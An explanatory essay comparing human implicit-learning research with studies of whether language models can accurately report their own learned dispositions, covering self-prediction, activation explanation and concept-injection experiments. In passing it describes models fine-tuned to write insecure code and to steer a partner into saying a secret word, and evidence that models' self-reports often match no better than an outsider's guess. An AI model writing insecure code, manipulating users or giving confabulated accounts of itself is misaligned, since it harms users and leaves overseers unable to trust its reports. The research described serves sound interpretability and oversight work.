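# How Language Model Self-Report Differs from Human Implicit Learning

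## What does human implicit learning suggest about what a model can say of itself?

Implicit learning is learning a regularity without intending to and without being able to state it fully. First languages are the usual example. Children pick up the grammar of the speech around them, and most adults who speak correctly could not write down the rules that their sentences follow. In explicit learning, such as solving a puzzle, a person tries out hypotheses and can usually explain the solution afterwards. In *Implicit learning*, Cleeremans, Destrebecqz and Boyer (1998) describe much the same definition of implicit learning, based on absent intention and hard-to-express knowledge, as one of the most neutral available.

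Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, learn from examples, as people do. Training on a vast body of text, and then on smaller sets of examples, gives a model habits that no programmer wrote down and that researchers have trouble finding by inspecting the program. Researchers would save a great deal of work if a model could describe these habits when asked. Such a description is a self-report, which is anything a person or a model says about its own behavior, the causes of that behavior or its internal states. Laboratory studies of people going back to the 1960s are a reason to expect little from a model's self-reports, because they seem to show that people often cannot say what they have learned from examples.

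### Artificial grammars

The psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967, in a study of how people learn an artificial grammar, which is an arbitrary set of rules for stringing letters together. Such a grammar can be drawn as a map in which each step from one point to the next adds a letter, and the string is complete when the route reaches an exit. Here is a simplified version of a grammar that Reber and several later researchers used.

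| Point on the map | What may come next |
|---|---|
| Start | M (go to 1) or V (go to 2) |
| 1 | T (stay at 1) or V (go to 3) |
| 2 | X (go to 4) |
| 3 | R (go to 2), T (then stop), or stop at once |
| 4 | R (stay at 4), V (go to 3), M (then stop), or stop at once |

The string MTTV follows the rules. M leads to point 1, the two Ts stay there, and V leads to point 3, where the string may stop. VXVRXVT is a longer string that also follows the rules. MXVT breaks them at its second letter, because only T or V may follow an opening M. All three examples come from Perruchet's (2008) review of the field, *Implicit Learning*.

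Participants in these experiments memorize a list of strings before the experimenter mentions any rules. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes a 1967 experiment in which one group memorized grammatical strings and another memorized random ones. The first group then judged which of 44 new strings fitted the rules. They got 79% right but could not report the rules. Scores in later studies have more often fallen between 55% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The basic result is solid, and Perruchet writes that a vast number of experiments have confirmed it, but researchers disagree about how to explain it. Reber held that participants had unconsciously extracted the rules, and much of the later dispute is about whether they had extracted any rules at all.

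### The sugar factory

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, two psychologists at Oxford, found a similar gap in tasks where people act on a system and watch it respond. In the best known of these tasks the participant manages a simulated sugar factory and sets the size of the workforce on each trial, trying to keep output at a target. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind the simulation:

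P(t) = 2 × W(t) − P(t − 1)

P is sugar output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, and t is the current trial. P and W both run from 1 to 12, and the computer sets any result outside that range to the nearest limit. On about two thirds of trials, it also shifts the output up or down by 1,000 tons. The target is 9,000 tons, but 8,000 and 10,000 also count as hits.

The factory behaves oddly because the formula subtracts the previous output. Suppose output is 3,000 tons and the manager hires 600 workers. Ignoring the random shift, output rises to 9,000. If the manager then keeps 600 workers, as seems sensible, output falls back to 3,000. The manager needs 900 workers to hold it at 9,000.

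Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments with tasks of this type and gave participants a written questionnaire afterwards. Practice made people significantly better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction helped people answer more questions correctly but did not improve their control unless they also talked aloud while working. Psychologists call it a dissociation when performance shows knowledge that report does not, or the other way round. Berry and Broadbent found one in each direction, which is why their study became standard evidence for two separate kinds of learning.

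The 1984 study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It also found that better controllers tended to do worse on the questionnaire, as if skill made the task harder to explain. Buchner and colleagues, including Berry herself, offer a more ordinary explanation. Good controllers spend most trials near the target, so they see less of what the factory can do than bad controllers. The questionnaire asks about transitions from anywhere in the system, so bad controllers have seen more of the answers. In the team's experiments, good control went with fewer different transitions, and more transitions went with better answers, though only under certain conditions. The team's 38 participants also improved less with practice than the original ones, from 7.6 to 9.1 hits in 30 trials, a gain that was not statistically significant. Practice may also just take longer to improve questionnaire answers.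 Shanks and St. John describe work by Penelope Sanderson, who found in a complex transport task that people's accounts of the system changed a good deal with experience before they became much more accurate.

### Why "cannot report" is hard to establish

Before claiming that people cannot report what they have learned, a researcher has to know what they have learned and ask about it in a way that would bring it out. Shanks and St. John turned these requirements into two criteria that later work has had to address. The information criterion requires the test of report to ask for the information that drives performance. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, which in practice means it must be at least as sensitive as the performance test.

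An experiment from 1961 shows how easily a study can ask people about the wrong information. Earlier researchers had asked people to say words at random and had murmured approval after every plural noun. The speakers produced more and more plural nouns without being able to say what earned the approval. Don Dulany found that they thought approval came for staying within the same category of things. This theory was false, but it worked, because a person who has just said "emeralds" and stays with gemstones will probably say another plural next, such as "rubies". The speakers could state the idea that guided them, but it was different from the experimenter's.

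Something similar happens with artificial grammars. In the grammar above, X never directly follows M, so anyone who remembers which pairs of letters have occurred can reject MXVT without understanding the map. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested this in 1990 by training some participants on whole strings and others only on the separate pairs. The two groups judged new strings equally well. Participants were also good at rejecting strings with an illegal pair, but much worse at rejecting strings that put legal pairs in an illegal order, such as MVXM. The pairs MV, VX and XM all occur in legal strings, but no route on the map produces MVXM.

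People can report the pairs they have learned. On a recognition test, Perruchet and Pacteau's participants rated only 3 of 25 pairs from training as less familiar than any new pair. Reber had seen signs of this in 1978, when he and Rhianon Allen asked people to justify their judgments. The participants did so for 821 of 2,000 strings, most often by pointing to a permitted or forbidden pair. Perruchet points out that Reber and Allen noted this knowledge but overlooked that it was enough to explain the scores. An experimenter who asks for rules when the participant has learned pairs will hear nothing useful and may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is unconscious.

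A different set of studies fails the sensitivity criterion. An open question such as "what did you notice?" is a poor test because people leave out what they are unsure of or think too trivial to mention. Recognition tests are better, but their results also depend on participants' effort. Perruchet describes two sequence-learning experiments with the same procedure. Participants recognized the training sequence no better than chance in one, but very well in the other, where they earned money for each correct answer.

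In 1991, Zoltan Dienes and colleagues showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. This test proved more sensitive than the grammar judgments, and the gap between performance and report disappeared when they used it. Defenders of unconscious learning replied that people may use the disputed implicit knowledge to pick the right letter. Shanks and St. John think that unlikely, but they admit that treating the test as a measure of conscious knowledge alone requires a strong assumption. The objection would be decisive for a language model. Choosing what comes next is all that a language model does, so this test would just measure its performance again.

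In 1998, Cleeremans and colleagues judged that most researchers leaned towards "no" on whether people can learn without awareness, although the debate was still lively. A comparison with language models can leave consciousness out and rely only on the claim that people who have learned from examples often perform better than they can explain. Shanks and St. John accept that studies have shown this many times, and dispute only the inference that the learning was unconscious. The claim still holds, though some of the gap between performance and explanation comes from bad questions.

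### What counts as self-report in a model

A language model is a large network of simple computing units. Its weights are numbers set by training that determine how it responds to any input, and they stay the same between conversations. Its activations are temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to the next word or word fragment, and a model writes a paragraph by making many forward passes in a row. The context is the text the model can read while producing its answer, including what it has already written.

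Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the weights slightly with each example so that responses like those in the examples become more likely. Researchers sometimes leave the original weights fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Either method can give the model a learned disposition, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, which is stored in the weights. People acquire such tendencies through experience.

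A model's self-report is text it produces about itself, such as a sentence about how it usually chooses, a label picked from a list, or a number on a scale. If a researcher predicts what the model will do by measuring its activations, that prediction is not a self-report. A self-report can be false, and the term does not imply any inner experience. Similarly, *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses "introspection" to mean accurate information that comes from access to one's own internal operations, whether or not consciousness is involved.

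If a model has just made twenty cautious choices that are still in its context, it can describe itself as cautious by reading them, and so could anyone else. An accurate answer is then no evidence of privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. Careful experiments therefore ask the model about itself in a fresh context, where the disposition can come only from the weights.

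The criteria of Shanks and St. John apply to models without much change. A researcher might fine-tune a model on gambles to make it favor risk, but the model might instead learn to prefer whichever option contains the larger number. Asking that model about risk would repeat the mistake with the plural nouns, because the question would be about what the researcher meant to teach rather than what the model learned. A single open question is also a much less sensitive test of what the model learned than thousands of recorded choices.

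### The analogy as an argument

Stated step by step, the comparison between people and models runs like this:

1. People learn many regularities gradually from examples, and they often cannot state what they have learned.
2. Language models acquire their dispositions gradually from examples.
3. So language models should often be unable to state their dispositions.

The second step rests on more than a loose resemblance. Psychologists were modeling implicit learning with neural networks long before chatbots existed. They most often used the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman proposed in 1990. It reads a sequence one element at a time and learns to predict the next by gradually adjusting its weights. Most of a language model's training is a scaled-up version of the same exercise. Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland showed in 1991 that such a network could reproduce how people perform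 on a reaction-time task with a hidden sequence, and Perruchet reports similar successes on other tasks. He also warns against reading too much into these successes, since ordinary memory and forgetting might produce the same performance in people without any calculation of probabilities.

These networks, however, reproduce only half of the human result. They learn the grammar, but they can output only letters, so their failure to describe it is no evidence about whether gradual learning makes knowledge hard to state. The argument that language models will share people's difficulty holds only if that difficulty comes from the way people learned and models learn in the same way. If it comes instead from something particular to the human brain, such as where speech gets its information, a language model might learn just as gradually and still be able to describe what it learned.

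Some early evidence points the other way. Plunkett and colleagues recount that Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models only on examples of risky choices, and the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. One such result does not refute a conclusion about what is often true, but it does make the question one for experiment, and research on human implicit learning supplies several predictions specific enough to test.

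1. Performance outruns report. A model should follow a learned regularity more accurately than it can describe it, as people do with letter strings.

2. Stated reasons match an outsider's guess. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in the 1970s that people explain their actions much as a bystander would. If models are alike in this, their self-reports should do no better than an observer control, which is a test of whether an outsider, or a question about systems in general, predicts the behavior equally well.

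3. A speaker cut off from the cause of an action invents one. The human evidence comes from patients whose two brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. Psychologists call the result confabulation, a sincere-sounding but false account of why one did something.

4. Knowledge without stored episodes cannot be stated. People with severe amnesia can still learn some things that they do not remember learning, and Paul Reber (2013) notes that what they can learn overlaps largely, though not perfectly, with implicit learning. A model keeps no record of its fine-tuning sessions that it could look up, so it ought to be in a similar position.

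5. Practice improves performance but not report. This is the sugar-factory result, and for a model it means that more fine-tuning on examples should sharpen the behavior and leave the description where it was.

6. Simple rules are easier to state. Neil Hayes and Broadbent had people try to make a simulated person friendly. In one version the simulated person's attitude depended on what the participant had just entered, and people described the rule very accurately. In the other it depended on the entry before that, and their descriptions were very poor. Shanks and St. John report that a later attempt to repeat the study failed to reproduce its main finding, which concerned the effect of distraction, so it is better evidence about reports than about separate learning systems.

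7. Implicit learning depends little on general ability. Children of four or five do about as well as young adults on many of these tasks, and several studies report good implicit learning in people with intellectual disabilities. Perruchet adds that researchers tend to choose tasks easy enough for everyone they test, and that differences often appear once the tasks get harder. In one study only listeners with experience of atonal music could learn regularities modeled on it. Carried over to models, the prediction is that weak and strong ones should acquire a simple disposition about equally well.

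Four facts about models could make these predictions wrong. The same network that produces a model's behavior also produces its statements about that behavior. It learned its vocabulary for describing itself, and many of its assumptions about what such descriptions contain, from text that people wrote about people. Researchers can choose a disposition to instill in a model, then train its self-reports against that known answer. Finally, a model has no separate speaking hemisphere or episodic memory system, so the divisions that explain some of the most striking human cases have no obvious counterpart in it.

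## Does it help that one network both acts and reports?

Berry and Broadbent's sugar-factory results seemed to show that people learn in two separate ways. If so, a gap between skill and explanation is unsurprising, because speech draws on a system that did not do the learning. A language model, by contrast, uses the same weights to choose between two gambles and to describe how it chooses.

So the model still uses its fine-tuned weights when it describes itself, and an outside observer has nothing equivalent. This could give the model access to what fine-tuning changed, but does not guarantee it, because a network cannot look up its own weights. During a forward pass, each layer uses its weights to transform activations, but passes on only the resulting activations, not the weights. Fine-tuning can make a model take every gamble without creating any activation that represents "I take every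 gamble". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a related point about activations. Every computation in a model uses them, even labeling a text as positive or negative, which nobody would call introspection. They contrast ordinary computer programs, which use the values in their memory, with "reflective" programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

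Without practice, models make poor use of having the same weights for acting and reporting. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with a hint attached. They asked it whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The model got only 8.9% of these predictions fully right, even though it already had every weight it needed to work them out. A copy fine-tuned on correct examples got 83.4%.

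### States and policies

A model might report on a state or a policy. A state is a pattern of activations in one forward pass. For example, when a model has just read an offer of $50 for certain or a coin flip for $120, its activations favor one of the two. A policy is a tendency across many inputs, such as taking the gamble in eight of ten cases. No single pass contains the policy, because each pass computes one choice.

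Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) define introspection formally in *Me, Myself, and π*. They write π(a|s) for the probability that a model continues text s with word a. The model is f-introspective for a property f, such as "the second word of the reply", if it can accurately compute f(π(a|s), s) without writing out any reasoning first. They call this policy introspection. Mechanistic introspection is the wider ability to compute facts that also depend on the weights, such as which activations or circuits the model used.

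Their definition covers the reply to a single prompt, but a learned disposition is an average over many. For risk-taking it could be written as

R = average over gambles g of P(risky option | g)

A researcher who asks a model "How risk-seeking are you?" in a fresh context is asking for something like R, but none of the gambles are in that context. People in the artificial-grammar experiments were asked for something similar. They could sense immediately that a string looked right, but the regularity behind that sense shows up only across many strings.

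### Three routes to a true report

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble, and the answer in every example is the gamble. They then ask the model in a new context about its attitude to risk, and it answers "risk-seeking". The answer is true, but the model could have arrived at it in at least three ways.

One way a model can report on itself is by reading an internal state. If the $50 offer is in the context, the activations already favor the coin flip by the end of the offer. When the model is then asked which way it is leaning, its attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier text to later text, can draw on those activations. The resulting report is about this choice on this occasion. This route is a poor source of general self-descriptions because a fresh context contains no offer, and so no leaning to read. Concept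 injection is meant to test this route by adding a known activation pattern to a running model and asking the model whether it detects the pattern.

A model could also use self-simulation, working out what it would do and reporting the result. Asked whether it would take the coin flip over $50, the network could compute its choice in the earlier layers and report it in the later ones. A general question about its attitude to risk is harder, because the network would have to come up with one or more typical gambles and generalize from them. It could also do this in writing, by inventing ten gambles, choosing an option in each and counting how often it took the risk. That would produce an accurate report, but anyone with access to the model could run the same ten gambles. Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* therefore credits a model with privileged access only if it beats another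 model that has equal resources and can see the first one's inputs and outputs.

The choices and the description could also have a common cause. Fine-tuning might add a push toward risk to the model's activations regardless of the text's subject. That push would make the model more likely to choose the coin flip when given a gamble and to write "risk-seeking" when asked about its character. The description would be true, even though the model produced it without checking for a leaning toward risk or imagining a choice.

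These routes fail in different circumstances. A second round of fine-tuning could make the model cautious about money but leave the general push toward risk in place. A model that simulates its choice will now predict that it takes the $50, but one whose self-description comes from the push will still call itself risk-seeking.

Researchers disagree about whether all of this counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and a report that comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They accept that self-simulation meets the first condition but not that it meets the second. A common cause would not meet the second either. For the comparison with implicit learning, the name matters less than whether the report is true and would stay true if the behavior changed.

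### A disposition and its description from one small change

The common cause is the easiest route to examine mechanically. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change to a model that would let it accurately describe a disposition it had learned. They trained models on three tasks from Betley and colleagues, none of which involved self-description: choosing risky gambles, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to make its partner say a secret word.

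The team used a common type of adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weight matrix W, so that the layer computes

h = (W + (α/r) × B × A) x

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output, α is a scaling constant and r is the rank, meaning the number of columns in B and of rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so A times x is one number. The adapter can then only add a multiple of one fixed pattern, B, and the input affects only the size and sign of that multiple.

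A rank-1 adapter on a single layer was enough for a model trained on risky choices to describe its disposition accurately in all of its scored answers, matching a rank-32 adapter on every layer. For insecure code, the small adapter scored 85% and the large one 82%. Both scored lower on the word game, where the small adapter got 66% against the large one's 72% when the secret word was "ring", and 56% against 68% when it was "spring". These figures slightly overstate the small adapter's performance, since its scores come from whichever layer worked best.

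Bozoukov and colleagues then removed the input's influence by using steering vectors, which are fixed patterns added to the activations in the same way for every input. One vector, the main direction in which the adapter had moved the activations, scored 100% on risk and 76% on code. Another, trained directly on the desired responses, scored 100% and 87%. In the word game, each vector either beat the small adapter or came within three points of it.

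The scores measure the accuracy of self-descriptions, so they do not directly show that one vector controls both the descriptions and the risky choices. But training a vector directly on examples of the behavior also produced the self-descriptions, as expected if the two have a common cause. The test questions are also fairly easy to pass. One is "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which calls for a one-word answer, so a vector that made risk-related words more likely in any context would score well. The word-game questions are harder, requiring, for example, a film title that contains the secret word, and the scores on them are lower.

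The vectors for risk and for code were nearly unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Risk vectors produced accurate self-descriptions about code only 18% to 22% of the time, and code vectors did so for risk about 10% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that this self-awareness is specific to each domain. That may be right, but they compared only what fine-tuning added. If the original network already had a general ability to describe its tendencies, fine-tuning would not need to add it, and the two vectors could still look unrelated.

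### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

A general push might explain why a model calls itself risk-seeking, but not how it could predict the second letter of its answer to a question it has never seen. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) used such predictions to test whether a model forecasts its own behavior better than an equally informed outsider. They note that Kadavath and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022, about what a model knows rather than what it does. Such a test is an observer control, and it bears on the prediction, drawn from Nisbett and Wilson, that self-reports are no more accurate than a bystander's guesses.

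Binder and colleagues recorded how a model responded to many prompts. Then they fine-tuned it on about 30,000 questions about those responses, such as whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. They fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on kinds of prompts neither had trained on. Neither model could write out any reasoning.

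Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a general difference in ability cannot explain the advantage. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But for the weaker GPT-3.5, the self-prediction advantage was only 0.8 points.

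Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating it. If asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the network would first arrive at "Fuji" and then extract the "u". Two further results fit this account. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, yet Llama's predictions also came to reflect how likely the alternatives were. The team also changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from a different model. On prompts where its old and new behavior differed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%, even though nobody had trained it to predict the new behavior. If it had been relying on memorized facts about itself, it should have kept predicting its old behavior.

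The models' ability to predict their own behavior was limited. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which would require simulating a long text in one pass. Training in self-prediction also did not consistently improve their results on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training task.

A deeper objection is that this advantage may not be specific to the self. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model predicting itself is the extreme case. Self-simulation would produce this pattern, because a network that uses its own response as its prediction will do well with any model that responds similarly, much as one twin might guess the other's choice by asking what they would choose themselves.

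### Close relatives do about as well

Li and colleagues studied the same question in a model's internal workings rather than its behavior, and their results clearly show the effect of similarity. Their main target was Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can break a model's activations down into features, which are directions that tend to become active for a recognizable kind of text, such as the names of cities. The team trained "explainer" models, including a copy of the target and several other models, to describe what a feature responds to when it is inserted into their input. A judge model then scored their descriptions of features held out from training. A second test asked for descriptions of whole activations, which none of the explainers had practiced on, and scored how well each description predicted where the pattern is active. Both scores are out of 100.

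| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |

The target beat the unrelated Qwen3-8B and the much larger 70B model, but closely related models did about as well as the target. The 70B model's activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's, so the team had to add a layer to translate between them. The 70B model scored 63.9 on features when that layer started from random values, and 74.1 when the team first trained the layer to match the two models' activations. Much of the advantage on this task therefore seems to come from representing information the way the target does. When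 Gemma-2-9B was the target, its chat version scored 57.1 and the target itself scored 43.5, which Li and colleagues attribute to the general benefits of chat training.

An explainer also needs less training data when it shares the code of the model it explains. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final judge score when explaining itself, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own, lower final score when explaining Llama.

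Two other tasks compared only Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, without any close relatives of either model. In one, the explainers predicted what would happen to the target's answer if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different prompt. Qwen was exactly right about itself 64.0% of the time, and Llama was exactly right about Qwen 54.1% of the time. When Llama was the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself when the researchers withheld the replacement activations from it, so most of its success did not depend on reading them. In the other task, the one with hints, Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. When Llama was the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%.

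These experiments test a slightly artificial form of self-explanation. The target model stayed frozen while a copy of it learned to explain it, so by the end the explainer differed slightly from the target.

### Explanations that keep up with behavior

Training a model to explain its behavior also changes that behavior, because each training step adjusts the weights that produce it. The recorded explanations therefore slowly go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that under the right conditions the model still ends up accurately describing its current behavior rather than its earlier behavior.

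They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and the hint task. First they recorded the original model's answers with and without the hint, and turned each pair into an explanation. If the model answered A with the hint and B without it, the explanation stated that removing the hint would change the answer to B. They then trained the model to minimize

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ × E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model and E is an average over examples. The first term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the recorded explanation e in reply to the question q. The second is the behavioral regularizer. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so this term grows as the model's answers y to ordinary prompts x depart from the original model's. The constant λ, normally 1, sets how much the regularizer counts.

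The regularizer slows the drift but does not stop it. On the hint task, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's about 86% of the time late in training, compared with about 54% without the regularizer. Some recorded explanations were therefore no longer true. For example, a model that once switched from A to B might now answer B with or without the hint. The correct explanation would then be "no change", but its training data would still describe a switch.

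Guo and colleagues compared the trained model's explanations with the record of its old behavior and with its current behavior. Where the two behaviors differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time on the hint task. They matched it 82% of the time when the model judged the conduct of people in Reddit posts, where the change was to the instructions that framed the story. For refusals, where the question was whether the model would still refuse a request if it had not been told who the user was, the figure was 63%. The model had received no examples of how its behavior had changed. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the regularizer, the explanations matched the old behavior better than the current one.

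Their explanation is that the network learns to reuse the computation behind its answer when it produces its report. It can learn the recorded explanations either by building a separate account of what the original model does or by working out its own answer and reporting that. The second way works only while the recorded explanations are mostly true of the network being trained, and the regularizer keeps them so. Once the network has learned to report its own answer, the report changes whenever the answer does.

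To check whether the new behavior was simply easier to explain, the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on explanations of that behavior. The copy matched them 78.5% of the time, which was no better than the first model had matched its old labels and worse than the first model had explained its own behavior.

They also took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the answer to one but not the other, and copied activations from one run into the other, one layer and position at a time. For each copy they measured how far the answer and the explanation shifted. Across positions, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the regularizer, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without it and 0.20 in the original model. Training with the regularizer therefore increased the overlap between the places in the network that affect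 the answer and those that affect the explanation.

This evidence is incomplete because the 0.89 concerns the answer with the hint, while the explanation has to state the answer without it. When the team measured shifts in the answer without the hint, those shifts correlated with shifts in the explanation for only one direction of copying. This measurement is noisier because the two prompts share less text, but the asymmetry remains unexplained.

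Guo and colleagues also varied the training on the hint task to find out when the effect vanishes.

| What varied | Effect present | Effect absent |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the regularizer (λ) | about 0.005 and above | 0 and very small values |
| Share of explanations that fit current behavior | 70% and above | 60% and below |
| Adapter rank | 96 to 256 | 32 to 80 |
| Learning rate (size of each training step) | higher rates | 0.000005, the lowest tested |

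The first two rows support the idea that the recorded explanations must stay mostly true of the model as it changes. The last row counts against it, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. At high learning rates, the model changed so much that the old explanations fitted it badly, yet its preference for its current behavior grew. The 70% threshold should not be treated as general either. It comes from runs at five times the usual learning rate, because false explanations did too little damage to measure at the usual rate. The effect still appeared when all the explanations described a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

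The row on adapter rank contrasts with the work of Bozoukov and colleagues, who needed only rank 1. The numbers are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ. But the contrast makes sense if a change in a single direction is enough to make a model name a disposition, while linking its explanations to the computation behind each answer takes more extensive changes.

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to implicit learning. Alongside the usual explanation training, they taught the model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences, without explanations. The model could then state how a hint affected its answers to those questions 90.5% of the time, and to new nonsense questions 79.8% of the time. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions predicted these results only at chance. So a model can acquire a behavior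 from examples alone and still report on it, if it has learned how to report from other material. The hope behind introspection adapters, which train models to describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning, is similar.

### Where the advantage disappears

All the successful self-predictions so far concern short answers, and most concern situations researchers set up. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied odd behavior that arises by itself in response to users' real prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The team built thousands of such investigations and trained models to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit to the prompt would change their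 own behavior.

The training improved the models' predictions, even on hint questions it had not covered. But the models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict both their own behavior and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, within the margin of error. All the trained models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the transcripts.

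This is hard to reconcile with the 25-point advantage that Li and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B on the hint task with almost the same pair of models, and Karvonen and colleagues do not know why the results differ. The length of the behavior may be one reason. A network can work out a one-letter multiple-choice answer in a single pass, but it cannot simulate in one pass how often it would make an odd mistake in a long reply, measured over 30 attempts. Length cannot fully explain the difference, because Binder and colleagues found no advantage when they trained models to predict whether a hint would influence them, and those answers were also short.

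Some other results fit the idea that a model has an advantage in predicting or explaining its own particular answers. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that models without special training predict properties of their own replies better than other models do, on average. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested models' explanations of particular answers and found that a model's own explanation helped predict what it would do next better than an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, even when that other model was stronger.

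Sharing a network doesn't help a model report facts from outside that network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites a finding that models are no better at judging their own sampling temperature than that of other models. Temperature controls how randomly the surrounding software picks each word from the probabilities the network supplies. It takes effect after the forward pass, so no activation in that pass reflects it. Overall, the review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

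The evidence for privileged access is weakest for broad tendencies, which are the closest match to what people fail to report after implicit learning. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with what they then did. The average correlation was 0.04 when models had only an abstract description of the behavior, and 0.19 when they also had a record of their past behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, reached 0.28 from the same record, and models made no better use of their own record than of another model's. On this kind of question, models do no better than an outside observer, like the bystander in Nisbett and Wilson's work, and sometimes do worse.

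## Can a model detect its own internal states without being trained to?

Most of the models that predicted or explained themselves well had first been trained on many examples. A model without this training might still be able to do something simpler, such as detect a pattern of activations while it is present. Researchers can test for this more strictly than psychologists can test introspection in people, because they can insert the pattern themselves.

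### How concept injection works

A psychologist who asks people what they are thinking about has no independent record to check their answers against. Showing someone a picture of bread makes a thought of bread likely, but the person has also seen the picture, so they could be reporting what they saw. Surgeons can stimulate a patient's brain, but they learn what it evoked by asking the patient.

Researchers can write a chosen pattern directly into a language model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used this technique to test self-reports. Lindsey calls it concept injection, and it has four steps.

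1. Find a pattern for the concept. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves a vector v that represents bread.
2. Explain the test. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
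3. Add the pattern. While the model reads the question and writes its answer, the researcher changes the activations h at that layer to h + αv, where α sets the strength. On control trials the researcher adds nothing.
4. Score the answer. A second model checks whether the answer claims to detect an injection and names the right concept.

The researcher knows whether a concept was injected, which one and how strongly, and can count hits and false alarms as in a hearing test.

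A model could correctly report an injection without detecting it internally. A model pushed towards bread will soon start writing about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own text. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the concept. Asking a yes-or-no question also helps, because a model pushed towards "love" and asked what it is thinking about may write "I am thinking about love" only because the push made "love" the most likely next word. To answer "yes" to a question about injections that it normally answers with "no", the model needs some internal sign that its state is unusual.

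### What the Claude models detected

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. They missed most injections, but when one reported an injection, it was very likely right.

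Among the other models, the more capable ones were not consistently better at the task. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests raised many false alarms. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, also raised a fair number, and none named injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. So the ability appears without training in detecting injections, but it seems to depend on post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

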